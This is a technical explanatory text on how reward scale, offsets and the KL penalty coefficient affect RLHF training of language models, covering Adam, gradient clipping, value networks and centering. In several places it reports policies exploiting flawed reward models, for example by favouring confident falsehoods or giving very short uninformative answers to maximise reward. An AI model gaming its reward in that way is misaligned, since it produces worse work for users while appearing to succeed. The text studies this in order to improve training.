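Suppose, with invented numbers, that a starting model gives an ordinary answer 80% of the time, a good answer 19% of the time and a confident falsehood 1% of the time. The true values of these answers are 0, 1 and −2, so the starting model's average is 0.17. Reward model A scores them 0, 1 and 2, and reward model B scores them 0, 4 and 6. Both wrongly score the falsehood highest, but B's mistake is smaller relative to its scale, because its gap between the falsehood and the good answer is half its gap between the good answer and the ordinary one, while A's two gaps are equal. The table gives the average true value of the best policy under each reward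 model.

| β | Trained on A | Trained on B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | −1.23 |

A researcher would choose B at β = 2 but A at β = 1. At β = 1, the policy trained on B gives good answers 68% of the time, against 37% for A, but it also gives the falsehood 27% of the time, against 5% for A. The standard deviation of the scores under the starting model is 0.43 for A and 1.65 for B, so B would need a β of about 3.8 to have the same effective coefficient as A at β = 1. B's policy would then average 0.32, ahead of A's 0.27. B is also ahead when each model gets its own best β, with an average of 0.42 against 0.27.

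In real training, a policy rarely reaches the optimum, and scores vary across thousands of prompts. But the reversal requires only that the true objective peaks and that the scores have different spreads.

### What experiments on β and scale have found

Few experiments change only the scale of the reward. The clearest is a toy simulation in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, which multiplied the reward by factors from 1/16 to 64 and treated this as multiplying the penalty by the inverse factor. Many more studies vary β with one reward model. By the equivalence above, these show how a change of reward scale would affect the objective, but not how it would affect the size of the gradient.

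Sweeps of the KL coefficient β mostly agree that a larger value reduces the policy's drift from the reference. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter chat models with PPO and several penalty weights. The looser the penalty, the higher the reward and the further the policy moved from its starting point. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found the same effect on drift with Dr. GRPO and a 1-billion-parameter summarizer, but a larger β also reduced exploration. The paper objects to relying on β because the penalty limits how far the policy moves but treats all directions alike, including those in which the reward model is reliable.

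The study by Zheng and colleagues also shows how hard it is to compare β between papers. They found a penalty with a weight of 0.05 critical for stable training, whereas Anthropic's researchers had used 0.001 and seen little effect. The weights differ fifty-fold, but the difference in effective strength could be larger or smaller, depending on the spread of each team's scores. PPO-max, the recipe Zheng and colleagues recommend, standardizes the rewards before adding the penalty. Its β is therefore measured in standard deviations per nat, which makes it much easier to carry over to another reward model.

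A KL penalty that is too weak or too strong can harm quality. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a model a reward of 1 if a check against retrieved documents finds no errors in its answer, and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.001, the model maximized its reward by giving very short, uninformative answers. In a small controlled experiment, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) trained a model with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. Raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, averaged over ten seeds. If accepted answers score 1 and rejected ones 0, the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so it keeps the starting model's ratio of correct to wrong answers among those accepted. Training with a weaker penalty had reached a better ratio, and the stronger penalty pulled the policy back toward the original one.

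These results come from different tasks, so they do not establish a generally safe range for β, even in effective units. Some methods are also less sensitive to β than others. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that its method, DAR, which replaces the policy gradient with a regression, performed well across the values of β tested. This may be partly because DAR also caps the weight of any one answer, which limits the effect of extreme scores.

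In small experiments, noise can completely hide the effect of β. Brown and colleagues varied β on two tasks, comparing PPO with their own algorithm. Their plot of final score against final divergence did not form a smooth curve, and they attribute most of the differences between runs to chance. Their default was β = 0.05 for both tasks, although one reward model was a 1-billion-parameter Pythia network and the other a version of GPT-2. That value may not have been equally strict for both, but a moderate mismatch would have been hard to detect in an experiment of that size.

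### Controllers that aim at a target KL

Some recipes fix the divergence in advance and let β vary. The underlying problem is to maximize the average score subject to a limit on the divergence:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\le K.$$

Multiplying the scores by c does not change which policy solves this problem, because c does not appear in the constraint. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the usual penalized objective is the Lagrangian form of this problem, with the penalty weight β as the multiplier. Each limit K has a matching β, which grows in proportion to the scores. In the two-answer example, a limit of 0.33 nats gives β = 0.5 for a gap of 1 and β = 1 for a gap of 2, and the policy is the same in both cases.

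In practice, an adaptive controller searches for this β during training. It measures the divergence after each step, raises β if the policy has drifted too far and lowers it if the policy has stayed too close. *Pixelis* (2026), a vision-language system, gives an explicit rule:

$$\frac{\beta_{\text{new}}}{\beta_{\text{old}}}=1+0.30\,e+0.05\,S+0.10\,\Delta e.$$

Here e is the measured KL per token minus the target, S is the running sum of these errors, and Δe is the latest change in e. The three numbers are defaults that set how strongly β responds to each. The target is 0.15 nats per token, and β can range from 0.001 to 100, which is wide enough for very different reward scales.

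A controller takes time to adjust β. If the divergence is 0.20 instead of 0.15, the term in e raises β by only 1.5% per update, so that term alone would take about 47 updates to double β. The accumulated error speeds this up, but *Pixelis* still allows a rise time of up to 200 steps. If two runs start from the same β but their reward models differ in scale, early training will differ even when both runs later settle at the target.

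Controllers can also miss the target or overshoot. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) ran PPO with an adaptive controller that started the KL coefficient at 0.05. Midway through training, the policy had drifted so far that the penalty outweighed the score, and the reward began to fall. Without the controller, PPO reached a higher reward at a much higher divergence. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control but still had to search for a starting coefficient between 0.2 and 0.4 and discard every run that ended with a divergence above 20 nats. When comparing reward models, it is therefore worth reporting the divergence each run reached.

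Even a perfect KL controller holds the policy to the same divergence for every reward model, although a policy trained with a more accurate reward model could probably diverge further before the true objective peaked.

Adaptive control is most useful when nobody can know the reward's scale in advance. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes a small model that has already been through reinforcement learning and uses its change in behaviour as a reward for a larger one. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the small model's probability after training divided by its probability before. According to the formula for the best policy, this equals

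$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x),$$

so the scale of the new reward depends on the r and β from the small model's own training. Neither can be recovered from the two saved models. The paper concludes that no single penalty weight can suit all pairs of models, and it adjusts the weight during training. Its controller responds to the sign of the new reward and has no target KL.

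Other adaptive schemes look similar but do not adjust β for reward scale. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trains models to find elements on a computer screen, multiplies β by the reward as a fraction of its maximum. The penalty therefore strengthens as the model improves, and the paper reports a gain of 1.8% over the best fixed β. But multiplying all rewards, including the maximum, by ten would leave the fraction, and therefore β, unchanged. Zhu and colleagues also tie the penalty's strength to the reward, to allow fast learning early on and limit exploitation later.

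### Training without a KL penalty

Many recent recipes for reasoning models set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty. Lambert lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN as examples. Lambert explains that training runs have become longer, so developers want the policy to explore further from its starting point, and that the rewards are less prone to over-optimization because they usually come from checking an answer.

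Without a KL penalty, the objective is the average score, and multiplying it by c leaves the best policy unchanged. According to *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, a scale factor in unpenalized training affects only how fast the policy learns and, depending on the step size, how stable learning is. Because of these effects, two runs that differ only in reward scale can still produce different policies after the same number of steps.

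Most of the recipes that dropped the KL penalty are ones in which reward scale was already a minor problem. An answer checker that returns 1 or 0 has the same units in every run, unlike reward models trained on preferences. Lambert reports that a KL penalty against a reference policy was still the most popular form of regularization for preference-based training in 2026. The *Wasserstein* paper describes the penalty as a last resort, because it limits the damage from a flawed reward model without repairing the flaw. Removing it from a comparison of preference-trained reward models would eliminate β as a factor, but would also leave each policy freer to exploit its reward model's flaws.

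## Reward scale, learning rate and the Adam optimizer

Without a KL penalty, the effect of the reward scale c on a training run depends mainly on the optimizer. Under plain gradient ascent, changing c has the same effect as changing the learning rate. Adam removes most of that effect, but several common parts of a training setup bring some of it back.

### Plain gradient ascent

Plain gradient ascent adds the gradient g, times the learning rate η, to the parameters θ. Multiplying the scores by c multiplies the advantages by c, unless the algorithm normalizes them, and the gradient grows with them:

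$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,(c\,g_t)=\theta_t+(c\,\eta)\,g_t.$$

With plain gradient descent, doubling the scores at a learning rate of 0.1 gives the same parameters at every step as keeping the scores and using a learning rate of 0.2. This is only true if the reward is the only term in the loss. If the loss also has a KL penalty with coefficient β, multiplying the scores by c has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by c and dividing β by c.

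A learning-rate sweep gives some idea of how large c has to be before it matters. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at five learning rates from 0.001 to 10. The runs at 0.1 and 1 ended with similar rewards, the run at 0.01 did worse, and the run at 10 collapsed. They used GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, so the units of the reward had no effect on their advantages. The results suggest that without that division, at a fixed learning rate of 0.1, a reward model with a tenfold wider spread would train the policy about as well, one with a tenfold narrower spread would do worse, and one with a hundredfold wider spread would cause a collapse. The comparison is inexact because changing the learning rate also scales the KL term, but their β was only 0.001.

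### One Adam step

In symbols, with m for Adam's running average of a parameter's gradient (the first moment) and v for that of its square (the second moment), one step is:

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,\qquad \text{step}=\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}.$$

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. The constants β₁ and β₂, usually 0.9 and 0.999, set how quickly older values decay in the averages and are unrelated to the KL coefficient.

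If every gradient is c times larger, m̂ is c times larger and v̂ is c² times larger, so √v̂ is also c times larger. *Adam* (2014), which introduced the method, points out that the two factors of c cancel when ε is zero. A parameter whose gradient is always 0.001 then moves by exactly η at each step, and so does one whose gradient is always 0.002. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m̂ shrinks but √v̂ does not, so the length of a step depends on how consistent the gradient's direction is, not on how large the gradient is.

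According to *Unit Scaling* (2023), a paper on low-precision training, Adam's updates are unaffected by a gradient multiplier c only if ε is zero and c is the same at every step. Weight decay does not break this invariance in AdamW, because AdamW applies the decay separately, after the division that cancels c, so the decay does not depend on c. *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization* nevertheless lists weight decay among the reasons why the cancellation is inexact.

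### The constant ε

*A Deafening Silence* (2026), a study of forgetting in language models, describes ε as a brake that multiplies each step by √v̂/(√v̂ + ε). This factor is close to 1 when √v̂ is much larger than ε, so the gradient's size does not matter. If √v̂ is much smaller than ε, the factor is roughly √v̂/ε and the step grows in proportion to the gradient, as in plain gradient ascent.

A rough calculation shows which case applies to a large model. Suppose the gradient of a 7-billion-parameter policy has a length of 1, a common clipping threshold. Its root-mean-square entry is then

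$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{7\times10^9}}\approx1.2\times10^{-5}.$$

Huang and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁵, almost the size of a typical gradient. This reduces a typical step to 0.54 times the length it would have with ε = 0. Doubling the gradient raises that factor to 0.71, so the steps become about 30% longer. With PyTorch's default of ε = 10⁻⁸, doubling the gradient lengthens them by only 0.04%.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured how far AdamW moved parameters per unit of gradient at a nominal learning rate of 10⁻⁶. At step 50 of a GRPO run on coding problems, this effective rate was mostly between 1 and 10, which implies values of √v between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. The table shows the effect of doubling the gradient across this range. This is an order-of-magnitude calculation, and the true entries may be smaller.

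| Size of √v̂ | Steps lengthen by, at ε = 10⁻⁵ | Steps lengthen by, at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 30% | 0.04% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 83% | 0.5% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 98% | 5% |

If the paper used the optimizer's stored v, before the correction for starting at zero, √v̂ would be about 4.5 times larger at that step. Doubling the gradient would then lengthen steps by 53 to 92% at ε = 10⁻⁵. Either way, Adam's step size would have depended strongly on gradient scale in that run with an ε of 10⁻⁵, but not with 10⁻⁸. Even 10⁻⁸ can dominate Adam's denominator in very large models whose gradients are even smaller.

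The share of entries with √v at or below ε also varies widely between layers, which a single figure for the whole model doesn't show. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) measured √v while training a 20-million-parameter language model from scratch. With ε at 10⁻⁶, √v was at or below ε for 40 to 71% of entries in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and for 38 to 63% in the output layer. The shares were much smaller in the layers between them. So a larger reward scale could lengthen the steps in some layers and barely change them in others, which no single change of learning rate would reproduce.

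Experiments that vary ε agree with the formula, though most come from ordinary language-model training. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the loss changed by less than 0.07 nats as ε rose from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁶, then worsened sharply at 10⁻⁴, where AdamW began to act like SGD. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an open language model, notes that some popular training code uses 10⁻⁵ by default. Lowering ε to 10⁻⁸ allowed larger updates early in training, and the loss fell faster.

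The closest test in reinforcement learning is a two-parameter toy problem in *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026). The gradient's size depends on a setting M, and some values of M slow learning with SGD. Adam removed most of this slowdown with ε = 10⁻⁸, but the slowdown remained with ε at 0.1 or 1. It also remained when the researchers deleted Adam's denominator and kept only the running average of gradients, so the division by √v̂ was responsible for removing it.

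The calculation above assumes that the gradients stay the same when the steps change. Kyo (2026), in *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε*, tested this assumption on the output weights of one rare token. Kyo recorded the gradients of a training run, calculated how far the weights would have moved on those gradients with a larger ε, and compared this with runs that used the larger value. When ε was 10,000 times larger, the weights kept 8.9 to 11.4 times more of their movement than the calculation predicted. When it was 1,000 times larger, the discrepancy narrowly missed the threshold Kyo had set in advance. The weights plausibly moved further than predicted because weights that move too little keep receiving gradients that push them the same way. The test covers one token in one family of models, but it suggests that percentages like those in the table describe a single step better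 than a whole run.

In Huang and colleagues' recipe, advantage whitening removes most of c before the policy's gradient reaches Adam, so their large ε matters less for reward scale than it appears to in the table. The large ε still makes step size depend on anything else that changes the gradient's size. If the gradients of their 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter policies had the same length, the damping from ε would multiply a typical step by 0.76 in the smaller model and 0.55 in the larger one, at the same nominal learning rate. RLOO and Dr. GRPO do not normalize the spread of the advantages, so c reaches Adam in full.

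### Gradient clipping

Under plain gradient ascent, gradient clipping can entirely remove the effect of reward scale. If every gradient is longer than the threshold, every step has the same length, and doubling the scores changes nothing. If no gradient reaches the threshold, even after scaling, multiplying the scores by c multiplies every step by c. If only some gradients exceed it, a larger c causes more clipping, so the average step grows by a factor of less than c.

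Clipping shrinks only gradients longer than the threshold, which changes how much each batch counts in Adam's running averages. Adam would cancel clipping too if clipping shrank every gradient by the same factor. Suppose the threshold is 1 and two batches produce gradients of length 0.5 and 2. The table shows their lengths after clipping at three reward scales.

| Reward scale | First batch | Second batch | Ratio |
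|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 to 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

Gradient clipping gives every batch equal weight in the average when scores are large, but a batch with an unusually large gradient dominates the average when scores are small. A reward model with occasional extreme scores could therefore train more steadily if its units were large, because clipping would act on more of its batches. Like β, the clipping threshold is a fixed number that the experimenter compares with a quantity measured in units of reward.

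### When the scale drifts

Adam's invariance also requires c to stay constant, and two real reward models rarely differ only by a constant factor. For example, reward model B may spread its scores twice as widely as A on the starting policy's answers but no more widely on the policy's later answers. Adam adjusts slowly to such a change because, with the usual settings, √v̂ reflects roughly the last 1,000 steps, while m̂ reflects roughly the last 10.

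If a parameter's gradient doubles after being steady for a long time, the numerator of Adam's update adjusts much faster than the denominator. About 35 steps later, each step is 88% longer than before the change, and after 1,000 steps it is still 18% longer. If the gradient halves instead, the steps shrink to about half their length over the first 35 steps. So for several hundred steps, Adam responds to a change in scale much as plain gradient ascent would.

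Many language model training runs are shorter than the window over which Adam averages squared gradients. Mukherjee and colleagues, for example, trained most of their models for 270 steps. Over so few steps, v̂ is close to a plain average of all the squared gradients since the run began, so a reward model that produces large gradients early will lead to relatively small updates for the rest of the run.

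The size of the gradient can drift during training even if the scores do not. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* studies robot controllers that draw each movement from a normal distribution around a preferred value. It proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, as training narrows this distribution, PPO's gradients grow at least in inverse proportion to its standard deviation. This helps explain why some researchers get better results with β₁ equal to β₂, which makes the numerator and denominator of Adam's update average over the same span of past gradients. The proof does not apply directly to language models, because they choose among discrete tokens, but unequal β₁ and β₂ cause the same mismatch between the two averages.

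### Penalties that do not scale with the reward

When the loss contains a KL penalty, Adam divides the combined gradient by a running estimate of its size. This cancels the overall factor c but leaves the ratio β/c, which sets the balance between the reward and the penalty. Under Adam, changing the reward scale therefore only changes the effective strength of the penalty. The table covers the case where the advantages are not normalized and clipping has no effect.

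| Optimizer | Reward only | Reward and a KL penalty with fixed β |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | Learning rate times c | Learning rate times c, and β divided by c |
| Adam with ε = 0 | No change | β divided by c |

Some recipes also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. The bonus's gradient does not depend on the scores either, so doubling the scores halves its relative weight. A reward model with widely spread scores will therefore tend to make the policy's answers less varied, and a researcher might mistakenly attribute that to the reward model's preferences.

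At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. The first Adam steps are therefore the same at every reward scale, even with a KL penalty, and the runs separate only after the policy has moved. Under plain gradient ascent, they separate at the first step.

### The value network

PPO's value network adds another loss, usually the squared difference between its prediction V and the return R, which is the total reward still to come. If the returns and errors both grow by a factor of c, this loss grows by a factor of c². The gradient for each parameter is proportional to the error times the sensitivity of V to that parameter, so the larger error alone multiplies the gradient by c. If the larger predictions come from final-layer weights that are c times larger, V also becomes c times more sensitive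 to the parameters in every earlier layer, and their gradients grow by a factor of c².

Reward scale matters most when the policy and the value network share layers. A tenfold increase in the scores can then multiply the policy's part of the gradient by 10 and the value network's part by 100. If the code normalizes the advantages, the policy's part does not grow, and the imbalance is even larger. Adam normalizes only the sum of the two parts, so updates to the shared layers increasingly serve to predict returns rather than to write better answers. PPO recipes balance the two by multiplying the value loss by a coefficient (0.1 in Huang and colleagues' recipe), but a coefficient that suits one reward model may be much too large or too small for another.

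If the policy and value networks are separate, Adam cancels the extra factors within the value network. But the predictions still have to move c times as far to match the returns, and Adam's steps don't get any larger. A value network that starts near zero therefore needs many more updates to predict returns of 500 than returns of 5, and until it does, it gives the policy a poor baseline. Huang and colleagues clip the value network's training to changes of about 0.2 from its earlier prediction, which slows it further when returns are large. The two networks can also affect each other through gradient clipping. If the code clips their gradients together, and the value network's gradient has a length of 10 and the policy's has a length of 1, a threshold of 1 shrinks both about tenfold.

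Many recipes copy the reward model's weights into the value network so that its predictions don't start near zero. Huang and colleagues did this and note that it can greatly improve the policy's early gradients. But the copy starts out in the reward model's original units. If the training code then multiplies all scores by 0.2, an answer that scored 4.5 earns a reward of 0.9, while the copied network still predicts about 4.5 at the last token. The advantage there therefore starts at about −3.6, even if the answer is good. Also multiplying the copied network's final layer, including its constant, by 0.2 would prevent the mismatch.

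Even without rescaling, a value network copied from the reward model starts with only rough estimates for earlier tokens. The reward model learns to score only the last token of an answer, and Huang and colleagues found that its outputs at other tokens were almost always negative. In one summary with a final score of 0.65, most of the earlier outputs they show were between −4 and −7. Training must then make large corrections to the value network, and their size depends on the reward model's units. RLOO and GRPO have no value network, so they avoid all of these problems.

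### Stopping early as a limit on divergence

In an idealized case, stopping after a fixed number of steps has exactly the same effect as a KL penalty. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, discuss natural policy gradient, a form of gradient ascent that measures each step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. When the policy has a separate adjustable number for each possible action, every step multiplies an action's probability by the exponential of η times its advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For a single prompt, the advantage differs from the score only by an amount that is the same for every answer and cancels, so after n steps

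$$\pi_n(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\,n\,r(x,y)\big).$$

This is the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/(ηn). In the earlier example of two equally likely answers whose scores differ by 1, stopping when ηn = 2 gives the better answer a probability of 0.88, the same as full training with β = 0.5. Doubling the scores raises that to 0.98 at the same stopping point, even though the objective has no KL penalty.

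A language model trained with Adam does not follow this formula, but its parameters can also move only a limited distance in a given number of steps. With steps of at most about 10⁻⁶, a parameter can move by roughly 0.00027 in 270 steps. It will usually move much less, because successive gradients in reinforcement learning partly cancel. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each new gradient and Adam's running average of earlier ones. It was −0.007 in reinforcement learning, which means the directions were unrelated, and 0.997 when the same kind of model learned to imitate example answers.

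While the policy is close to its starting point, the divergence grows with the square of the distance the parameters have moved. Doubling the learning rate in a short run can therefore roughly quadruple the divergence if the direction of movement stays the same. Doubling the scores has the same effect under plain gradient ascent but almost none under Adam with a small ε.

A mismatch in β also matters more in a longer run. Huang and colleagues trained on a million summaries in batches of 512, with four updates per batch. That is about 7,800 updates, enough for the penalty to shape the policy. In a run of a few hundred small steps, training may end long before the penalty becomes important, and the learning rate and step count are then the main limits on divergence. Two reward models with quite different effective KL coefficients could therefore produce similar policies in a short run but clearly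 different ones in a long run.

### Reward scaling experiments in simulated control

Researchers noticed the effects of reward scale in simulated robots several years before they used reinforcement learning to train language models on a large scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested the common trick of multiplying all rewards by a constant, often 0.1. They used DDPG, an algorithm in which one network predicts an action's total future reward and a second learns to choose actions that the first rates highly. They ran each setting with five random seeds.

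The reward multiplier often had a large effect, but the best value differed between tasks. On HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged animal learns to run, DDPG failed to learn when the multiplier was below 0.01. Adding layer normalization, which standardizes the activity inside a network, changed the pattern, so the researchers attribute the effect to the way deep networks learn by gradients. DDPG implementations usually train with Adam, so the learning rate alone is an unlikely explanation. The network that predicts rewards is a more likely one, because its targets scale with the multiplier.

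PPO is also sensitive to reward scale. According to Hsu and colleagues, Logan Engstrom and coauthors reported in 2020 that reward scaling was crucial to PPO's success. Their scheme divided each reward by a running standard deviation of the accumulated rewards. Hsu and colleagues found that multiplying rewards by a constant worked just as well on tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. On the Humanoid, Walker and Hopper tasks, scaling more than doubled the average reward compared with no scaling.

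Scaling by a constant is enough, so the benefit cannot come from tracking changes in scale during training. Hsu and colleagues suggest that scaling brings the rewards into line with the value network's first predictions. To check this, they plotted the normalized advantages over the first 100 training steps. Without scaling, the distributions were lumpy, which they read as a sign that raw rewards dominated the advantages. Scaling made the distributions smoother, especially on the three tasks where it helped most.

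This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, and Hsu and colleagues say further work should test whether a better starting point for the value network could replace reward scaling. Their settings do fit the explanation. The value network's learning rate was 0.00002, one fifteenth of the policy's, so under Adam its predictions would have taken a long time to reach large returns. The advantages in their plots were already normalized, which removes any constant factor from the policy's gradient but cannot correct a value network whose predictions are on the wrong scale.

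Toklu, Liskowski and Srivastava (2020) tested Adam at very different reward scales in *ClipUp*. They trained a 16-parameter controller to land a simulated spacecraft, using an evolutionary method that tries random changes to the parameters and moves towards the ones that score well. Their own optimizer, ClipUp, sets every gradient to a fixed length, adds momentum and caps the resulting step, so the reward scale cannot affect step length. The table shows final scores averaged over ten runs, with three step sizes for Adam. In the first row, the evolutionary method used only the ranking of the scores.

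| Rewards | ClipUp | Adam, 0.15 | Adam, 0.175 | Adam, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks only | 270 | 255 | 242 | 264 |
| Raw | 270 | 198 | 236 | 199 |
| Multiplied by 1,000 | 263 | 140 | 212 | 246 |
| Divided by 1,000 | 263 | 200 | 187 | 112 |

The table only weakly supports Toklu and colleagues' conclusion that Adam needs new settings for each reward scale. Adam's scores do not rise or fall consistently with the scale. Multiplying rewards by 1,000 lowers the score at a step size of 0.15 but raises it at 0.2. Their ε was 10⁻⁸, and scores in this task differ by tens or hundreds of points, so even after division by 1,000 the gradients should be far too large for ε to matter.

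Reward scale also affected the experiment through the search width, which the method adjusts with a plain gradient step that bypasses Adam. Large rewards push this adjustment to its limit of 20% per iteration, while tiny rewards almost stop it. ClipUp's runs used the same rule and hardly changed, so the search width could explain the results only by interacting with Adam's step size. Chance may also explain part of the results, since the paper's table gives no spread across the ten runs. The comparison shows that a training system containing Adam can be sensitive to reward scale, but it is weak evidence that Adam's own update is sensitive to it.

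### Adam and SGD for language models

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning for language models needs Adam at all. They trained three models with rewards from automatic checks of the answers, using AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and SGD at 0.1. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, with outputs limited to about 3,000 or 8,000 tokens.

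| Model | Token limit | AdamW | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3,000 | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8,000 | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3,000 | 46.0 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8,000 | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8,000 | 27.6 | 29.6 |

On coding tests, SGD was ahead by more than 8 percentage points with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. In a longer, 500-step run on a mixture of puzzles, it was behind by 0.6 to 1.5 points. Most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret, because two of the six benchmarks are AIME competitions with only 30 questions each, so one answer is worth 3.3 points. But SGD clearly did not fail, although it usually does when researchers train large language models to predict text.

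The paper's explanation is that √v varies less between parameters in reinforcement learning, so dividing by it does little more than set an overall step size. The standard deviation of √v was 22 times smaller in reinforcement learning than in training on example answers. That comparison is inconclusive, because a standard deviation also shrinks when all the values shrink, and the effective learning rates in the paper's coding run ranged from 0.1 to 100. The benchmark results are better evidence than the explanation.

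SGD stores no running averages, which cut peak memory use by 15.7 gigabytes with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but it also removes a safeguard against differences in reward scale. In these GRPO experiments, dividing by the group's standard deviation kept the advantages in the same units throughout. When the researchers switched to PPO, the 1.7-billion-parameter model needed a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, so one SGD setting did not suit both ways of computing advantages. With RLOO or Dr. GRPO, only gradient clipping would cancel the reward scale, and only on the steps where it acts. A researcher who used SGD with either algorithm to train policies on two reward models at the same nominal learning rate would in effect give each reward model a different one.

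## Subtracting a mean: centering by dataset, batch and prompt

Adding the same amount b(x) to a reward model's score for every answer to a prompt x does not, on average, change the length of the gradient or its balance with the KL penalty, whereas multiplying the scores changes one or both. But adding b(x) can make training noisier, and it changes the objective in recipes that compare scores with a fixed number or pass them through a nonlinear function.

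### The average gradient and its noise

A policy's probabilities for all possible answers to a prompt always add up to 1. Subtracting a baseline b(x) from every score therefore removes nothing from the expected gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b(x)\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

$$=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

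The expected gradient is an average over every answer the policy might write, but training estimates it from a sample. Suppose a prompt has two answers, which score 10 and 11, and the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of the better answer, starting at even odds. If the policy samples the better answer, the gradient estimate is 11 × 0.5 = 5.5. If it samples the worse one, the estimate is 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average is 0.25, but the standard deviation is 5.25, which is 21 times as large. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from both scores makes both estimates 0.25, so the standard deviation falls to zero.

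This noise shrinks Adam's average step because Adam divides by the root-mean-square gradient, which includes the noise. With one sampled answer per step, the average Adam step in this example is about 5% of the learning rate without the baseline and 100% with it. Gradient clipping is worse here, because a threshold of 1 turns gradients of 5.5 and −5 into 1 and −1, which average to zero, so the policy learns nothing about which answer is better. Larger batches reduce both effects. Averaging 512 answers lowers the noise to 0.23 and raises the average Adam step to 73% of the learning rate.

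The proof also doesn't cover PPO's limit on the probability ratio, because the limit that applies depends on the sign of the advantage. An offset that turns a negative advantage positive therefore changes which updates PPO clips.

### Four kinds of centering

The simplest method is to add one constant to the reward model's scores before reinforcement learning begins. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues chose the constant so that human-written reference summaries scored 0 on average. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, did the same with demonstrations written by its labelers. OpenAI's 2019 code, which Huang and colleagues reconstructed, set both the mean and the variance of the scores for answers from the original pretrained model, before and after training the reward model.

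Subtracting a single constant removes the difference in overall level between two reward models, but not offsets that vary by prompt. The constant also stays fixed while the policy improves. For one Reddit post, Huang and colleagues show a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scoring the starting policy's summary at −3.4, the human reference at −1.7 and the PPO-trained policy's summary at 2.9. If scores like these are typical, subtracting the references' mean score will leave most answers with positive scores late in training.

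Subtracting each batch's mean accounts for the policy's progress, but that mean still averages over different prompts. The table adds a second prompt, whose answers score 0 and 1, to the earlier example.

| Centering | Answers scoring 10 and 11 | Answers scoring 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 11 | 0, 1 |
| Batch mean (5.5) | 4.5, 5.5 | −5.5, −4.5 |
| Prompt mean | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |

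Subtracting a batch mean gives both answers to the first prompt positive rewards and both answers to the second negative ones. The expected gradient is still right, because the probabilities of all possible answers can't rise together, so the offset shared by all answers to a prompt cancels. But the policy samples only a few possible answers, so a step on the first prompt makes those few more likely and all the others less likely, including better ones. In the one-parameter example, the batch mean cuts the first prompt's noise from 5.25 to 2.5 but raises the second's from 0.25 to 2.5.

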